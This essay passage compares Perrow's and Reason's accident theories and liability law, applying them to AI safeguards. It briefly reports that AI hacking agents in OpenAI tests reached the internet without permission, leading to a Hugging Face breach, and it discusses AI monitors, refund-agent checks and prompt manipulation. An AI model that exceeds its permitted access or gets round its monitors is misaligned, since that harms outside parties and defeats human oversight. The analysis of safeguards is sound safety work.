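| Wider monitoring | Repair | It covers activities that nobody was watching |
| Pauses in training | Abstention for a time, and some decoupling | They prevent new incidents while staff look for the causes |
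| Halted hacking tests | Abstention for a time | The tests cannot cause harm while they are stopped |
| Limiting GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a few testers | Decoupling | Fewer people can connect those abilities to outside systems |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra's release | Abstention | The public does not get the model, at least for now |
| Proposed safety cases | Depends on the result | A weak case could lead to repair, redesign or abstention |

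Most of the abstention was temporary and mainly for repair. OpenAI said it would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reason would probably have approved, if the lab used the time to correct general types of weakness. Perrow would have asked whether it should resume the same work at all. The second, wider pause came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which suggests the earlier repairs had left important gaps.

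Simplification is the first remedy in Perrow's theory, but none of these measures simplifies the system. A laboratory could simplify its tests by running fewer agents at once, giving them fewer tools or removing shared software that they do not need. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could also have left out the tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Such changes might make a test less realistic, but they remove possible interactions without anyone having to predict them.

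The arithmetic applies most directly to wider monitoring. A monitor is very valuable where there was none before, as in the OpenAI tests, because it is then one of the first layers. A third AI model that reads the same text as two similar ones adds much less protection.

A safety case may expose a weak layer before anyone relies on it if the developer has to show that its safeguards do not share a cause of failure. If the developer only has to list its safeguards, it has a reason to add more.

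### Questions to ask before adding a layer

1. What would this layer stop, and can that event actually happen?
2. Which harmful cases does it catch that the existing layers miss?
3. What could make it fail at the same time as another layer? Possible causes include a shared model family, supplier, network or budget.
4. What happens if it breaks or gives the wrong answer?
5. Will it make the system harder to understand, or bury staff in alarms?
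6. What risks will people take, or what checks will they drop, because it exists?
7. How would anyone notice that it had stopped working?
8. Could a simpler design, a lower limit or a slower process remove the danger instead?

The question about noticing a failure is easy to overlook with AI. In Yang's experiment, one checker received 112 batches. For 50 of them, the provider used a different version of the model from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a record of which version had answered each call. Without such records, a company might not know that its safeguard had been replaced.

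The questions can settle a choice for the shop whose AI model pays refunds. The shop could add a second model from the same family to check each payment. But that model might make the same mistakes as the first, a customer's message might mislead both, and staff might stop looking at the payments. A limit of 100 refunds a day has none of these problems. Its main drawback is that some honest customers will have to wait, and the shop would soon hear about those delays. The shop should set the limit first, then test whether a second checker catches anything that still gets through.

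## If an accident was inevitable, who is to blame and who pays?

Even a company that chooses its safeguards well may have an accident. The questions of who caused it, who deserves blame and who should pay can have different answers. The technician who missed a server helped cause Knight Capital's loss. According to one account, the installation script reported success. If so, the technician deserves little blame. The firm's owners bore most of the cost, whatever they had done themselves.

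### Where each theory puts the blame

Perrow thought that in a typical system accident, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. That clears the operators, designers and managers of blame for the accident itself, so any blame falls on the decision to build and run the system. Perrow cared about who would be hurt by such decisions. He thought operators might reasonably bear a system's risks, but users and bystanders less so, and future generations least of all.

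The people who chose the system have a poor excuse if they say the accident was inevitable, because the more certain an accident is, the less they can claim to be surprised by it, even if they couldn't predict which part would fail. They have a better excuse if they mean only Perrow's weaker claim, that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, because that is also true of ordinary activities such as running a bus service. Blame then depends on how large the risk was, what people gained from it and whether those in danger had any say.

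Reason moved blame from operators to earlier decisions, but in his 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, he rejected a culture with no blame at all. He recommended a "substitution test", which is to consider whether someone else with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little. Reckless acts and sabotage still deserve punishment.

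The test is harder to apply to managers. Eastern Air Lines' director of engineering had asked other airlines about their procedures before he concluded that Eastern's was sound, and a competent replacement might well have agreed with him. If a whole industry shares a bad habit, everyone in it passes the test. American courts dealt with this problem in 1932, in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat that lost its barge in a storm. The tug had no working radio to receive the forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

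Reason's critics also worry that tracing an accident to many latent conditions spreads the blame so widely that no one is held responsible. That can happen. In the 1990s, two American fighter pilots flew past two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, looked at them in clear weather, and then shot them down. A study by Scott Snook, which Perrow praised, traced the accident to many small mistakes and organisational mismatches. The US Air Force court-martialled one officer, who had been on a radar plane, and the jury acquitted him.

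Sharing blame with others does not reduce a person's own. If three inspectors each sign for a check they knowingly skipped, each deserves as much blame as if the other two had done their jobs. The cost of an accident, however, is a fixed sum that has to be divided. To keep victims from going uncompensated when many people are at fault, some American states let an injured person recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who must then pursue the others for their shares.

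### What the law makes of a system accident

To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The harm from a true system accident may still count as foreseeable, because courts do not always require anyone to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy explored an open manhole that workmen had left unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. Britain's highest court held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. By similar reasoning, a reactor's owner might not escape liability by showing that nobody had foreseen how four failures would combine, since everyone knew that a reactor could overheat.

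Reasonable care is a better defence. An owner who has taken every reasonable precaution is not negligent just because an accident happened. In Perrow's typical system accident, the owner has taken those precautions almost by definition, so the victims may get nothing. The defence does not fit most of the accidents Reason wrote about, because they involved an ignored warning or a missing check, which is what victims' lawyers look for.

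Strict liability makes the owner pay without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, tells courts to consider:

- how likely harm is
- how serious it would be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits its location
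- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

The point about reasonable care is close to Perrow's test for a normal accident. An appeal court relied on that point in 1990, after a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability, reasoning that leaks of this kind happen through carelessness and that negligence law was therefore enough to deter them. In Perrow's terms, the leak was a component failure accident.

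Posner also explained that strict liability, unlike negligence law, gives a company a reason to move a dangerous activity, or do less of it, when more care would not help. Perrow wanted much the same result when he called for "making risk taking expensive for the system", running smaller operations and moving plants away from cities.

Suppose a plant earns $10 million a year. Despite all reasonable care, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost outsiders $20 billion, an average of $20 million a year. Under negligence law, the careful owner pays nothing and keeps the plant open. Under strict liability, the expected bill is twice the profit, so the owner has a reason to close it. But if the owner is worth only $1 billion, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected bill falls to $1 million a year and the plant stays open.

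This is a serious limit on Perrow's proposal, because a company could not pay for the accidents he feared most. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to sell enough of it. For nuclear power, Congress instead limited what the industry has to pay after an accident, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability. When a company caused a smaller harm that could have become a disaster, courts would add damages for the disaster it had risked. Courts may not accept that every system is abnormally dangerous. Common use counts against strict liability, so a test of hundreds of hacking agents is a much better candidate than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

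### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody proves they were careless. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and it is due to apply to products that reach the market after that date.

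A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they were harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. This could be nearly impossible with an opaque AI model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules shift some of the burden of proof from the injured person to the manufacturer.

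Manufacturers also have a defence that matters for both theories. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice read the same defence narrowly, holding that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what its competitors usually did.

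A company that missed a fault in its model would therefore have a weak defence if an available auditing method could have found the fault. Its defence would be stronger after an accident of the kind Downer described, in which the best experts shared a reasonable but false belief. A company that keeps updating a product also has to take into account what people discover while the product remains under its control.

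Perrow would probably have disliked this defence, because it protects a company that chose to sell something nobody understood well enough. Finland and Luxembourg took that view and excluded the defence under the old directive. The new directive lets countries keep such exclusions and, under certain conditions, add new ones for particular kinds of product.

| Legal rule | What the injured person has to show | Likely result after a true system accident |
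|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A lack of reasonable care and a foreseeable kind of harm | The owner escapes |
| US strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Harm from an activity that remains highly dangerous despite reasonable care | The owner pays |
| EU product liability | A defect that caused a kind of harm the directive covers | The manufacturer pays, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |

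The directive compensates only individuals, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to claim for a break-in. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would shift liability for AI in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act, from Cynthia Lummis, would leave more of the responsibility with professionals, such as doctors, who use AI systems. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over that use if they publish certain technical information.

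### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path well. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds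 before the impact, and the delay used up nearly all of that time.

Reason would have found many latent conditions at Uber. The company had cut each car's crew from two people to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving.

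Even so, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacent drivers as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

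Investigators found many causes, but only one person was convicted. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber paid members of Herzberg's family under a private settlement reached within weeks of the crash.

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control. The operators at Three Mile Island are one of her main examples.

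Vasquez is a less sympathetic case than those operators, who had followed their training, because she broke Uber's rules by looking at a phone. But she can deserve some blame and still receive too much. Most people's attention would drift if they sat alone for hours in a car that nearly always drove well, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed. Kroll and colleagues see the same risk in much current AI safety work, which they say is "laundering responsibility for safety" to front-line developers and people who use AI tools.

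### Reason's paper at the Post Office inquiry

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built for Britain's post offices, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office prosecuted many subpostmasters, who ran its branches, for stealing the money. At a final hearing of the public inquiry, the Post Office's own barrister called this the most widespread miscarriage of justice in British legal history (transcript, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *17 December 2024*, 2024).

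Reason's 1990 paper is part of the inquiry's evidence, and the inquiry's record links it to only one party, the government department that oversees the Post Office. In its closing statement, the Department for Business and Trade (2024) cited the paper for the Swiss cheese model and described Horizon as the place where the holes had aligned. The department explained that about a hundred ministers share responsibility for 423 agencies and other public bodies. It concluded that "it would be wrong to lay blame at the feet of Ministers" for not concentrating on occasional complaints about Horizon.

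The department apologised and accepted that the government was "ultimately responsible and accountable" for the Post Office. This position is at least coherent, because a minister can be accountable for something without deserving personal blame for it.

But Reason's paper gives the department little support. He thought that people in senior positions had the most opportunity to create latent conditions, while the department cited him in arguing that the people at the top should be cleared. Its statement also called the government's distance from the Post Office a "specific and intentional design feature". Under Reason's theory, investigators should look for latent conditions in design decisions like that one.

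The Swiss cheese model also describes what went wrong poorly, because the layers of oversight were not independent. Ministers relied on a government body, later named UK Government Investments, which relied on the Post Office. That body admitted, in submissions published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), that it had at times been too trusting of assurances from the Post Office and Fujitsu. The department's barrister told the hearing that the department's officials seemed to have done little more than repeat what the Post Office told them. False information from one source had got past several layers, which makes this a common-mode failure.

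The department had evidence that ministers lacked information rather than interest. In 1999 Alan Johnson, then the minister responsible, halted the installation of Horizon when he heard about accounting problems, and let it resume only after receiving assurances. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive, later assured another minister that there was no reason to think any conviction unsafe, without mentioning legal advice that raised doubts. But one minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, had lost confidence in her officials' advice by August 2015, so it was possible to recognise that the assurances were unreliable.

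The department also argued, as Perrow might have, that more layers of oversight make a system more complex and harder to manage, and that after a point they "may make matters worse". A former head of the department had testified that an extra layer with no extra information can make the facts harder to reach. At the hearing, though, the department's barrister accepted that an internal policy team might have uncovered some of the problems. The department created one in 2018.

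The Post Office's barrister also pointed to failures of structure and governance, "not to excuse but to explain" what individuals had done. Howe + Co (2024), the law firm representing 157 subpostmasters, assistants and relatives, rejected this explanation: "This was not a computer problem this was a people problem."

The law firm was right on an important point. Reason's substitution test protects people who made an honest mistake that others would have made, but not someone who knowingly gives a false assurance. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, has already found that the organisation's leaders ought to have realised the system was unreliable. Instead, they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when prosecuting subpostmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

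Sir Wyn Williams has not yet published his findings on individual blame. In July 2026, he wrote that he was sending warnings to the people and institutions he intended to criticise, and that the rest of his report was still some months from being ready (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). The police are waiting for the report before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. In 2024, Lee Castleton, one of the victims, told ITV News, "Currently, no person has lost their liberty or their job" (*'There is no justice without accountability'*).

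Compensation has come faster than blame, but slowly enough that some victims died before receiving it. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* gives a total of about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, an average of roughly £120,000 each. Since the government owns the Post Office, which loses money, taxpayers bear much of this cost, though they had almost no part in causing the scandal.

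### Official probes of the 2026 AI incidents

American officials have begun to examine AI companies too. In September 2026 Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, that investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

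These inquiries could fill the largest gap in the evidence. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, but the FTC can compel a company to provide documents and testimony. Investigators could find out who saw the warnings in May and June, what they understood, and who had the authority to stop the test.

The answers would matter in a negligence case. OpenAI described the breach as a rare and unexpected confluence of events, which sounds like a claim that it was unforeseeable. But staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission, and under *Hughes* a court would probably not require them to have predicted the exact target. OpenAI would do better to argue that it took reasonable care, though its public admission that it should have responded sooner to some early signals makes that harder.
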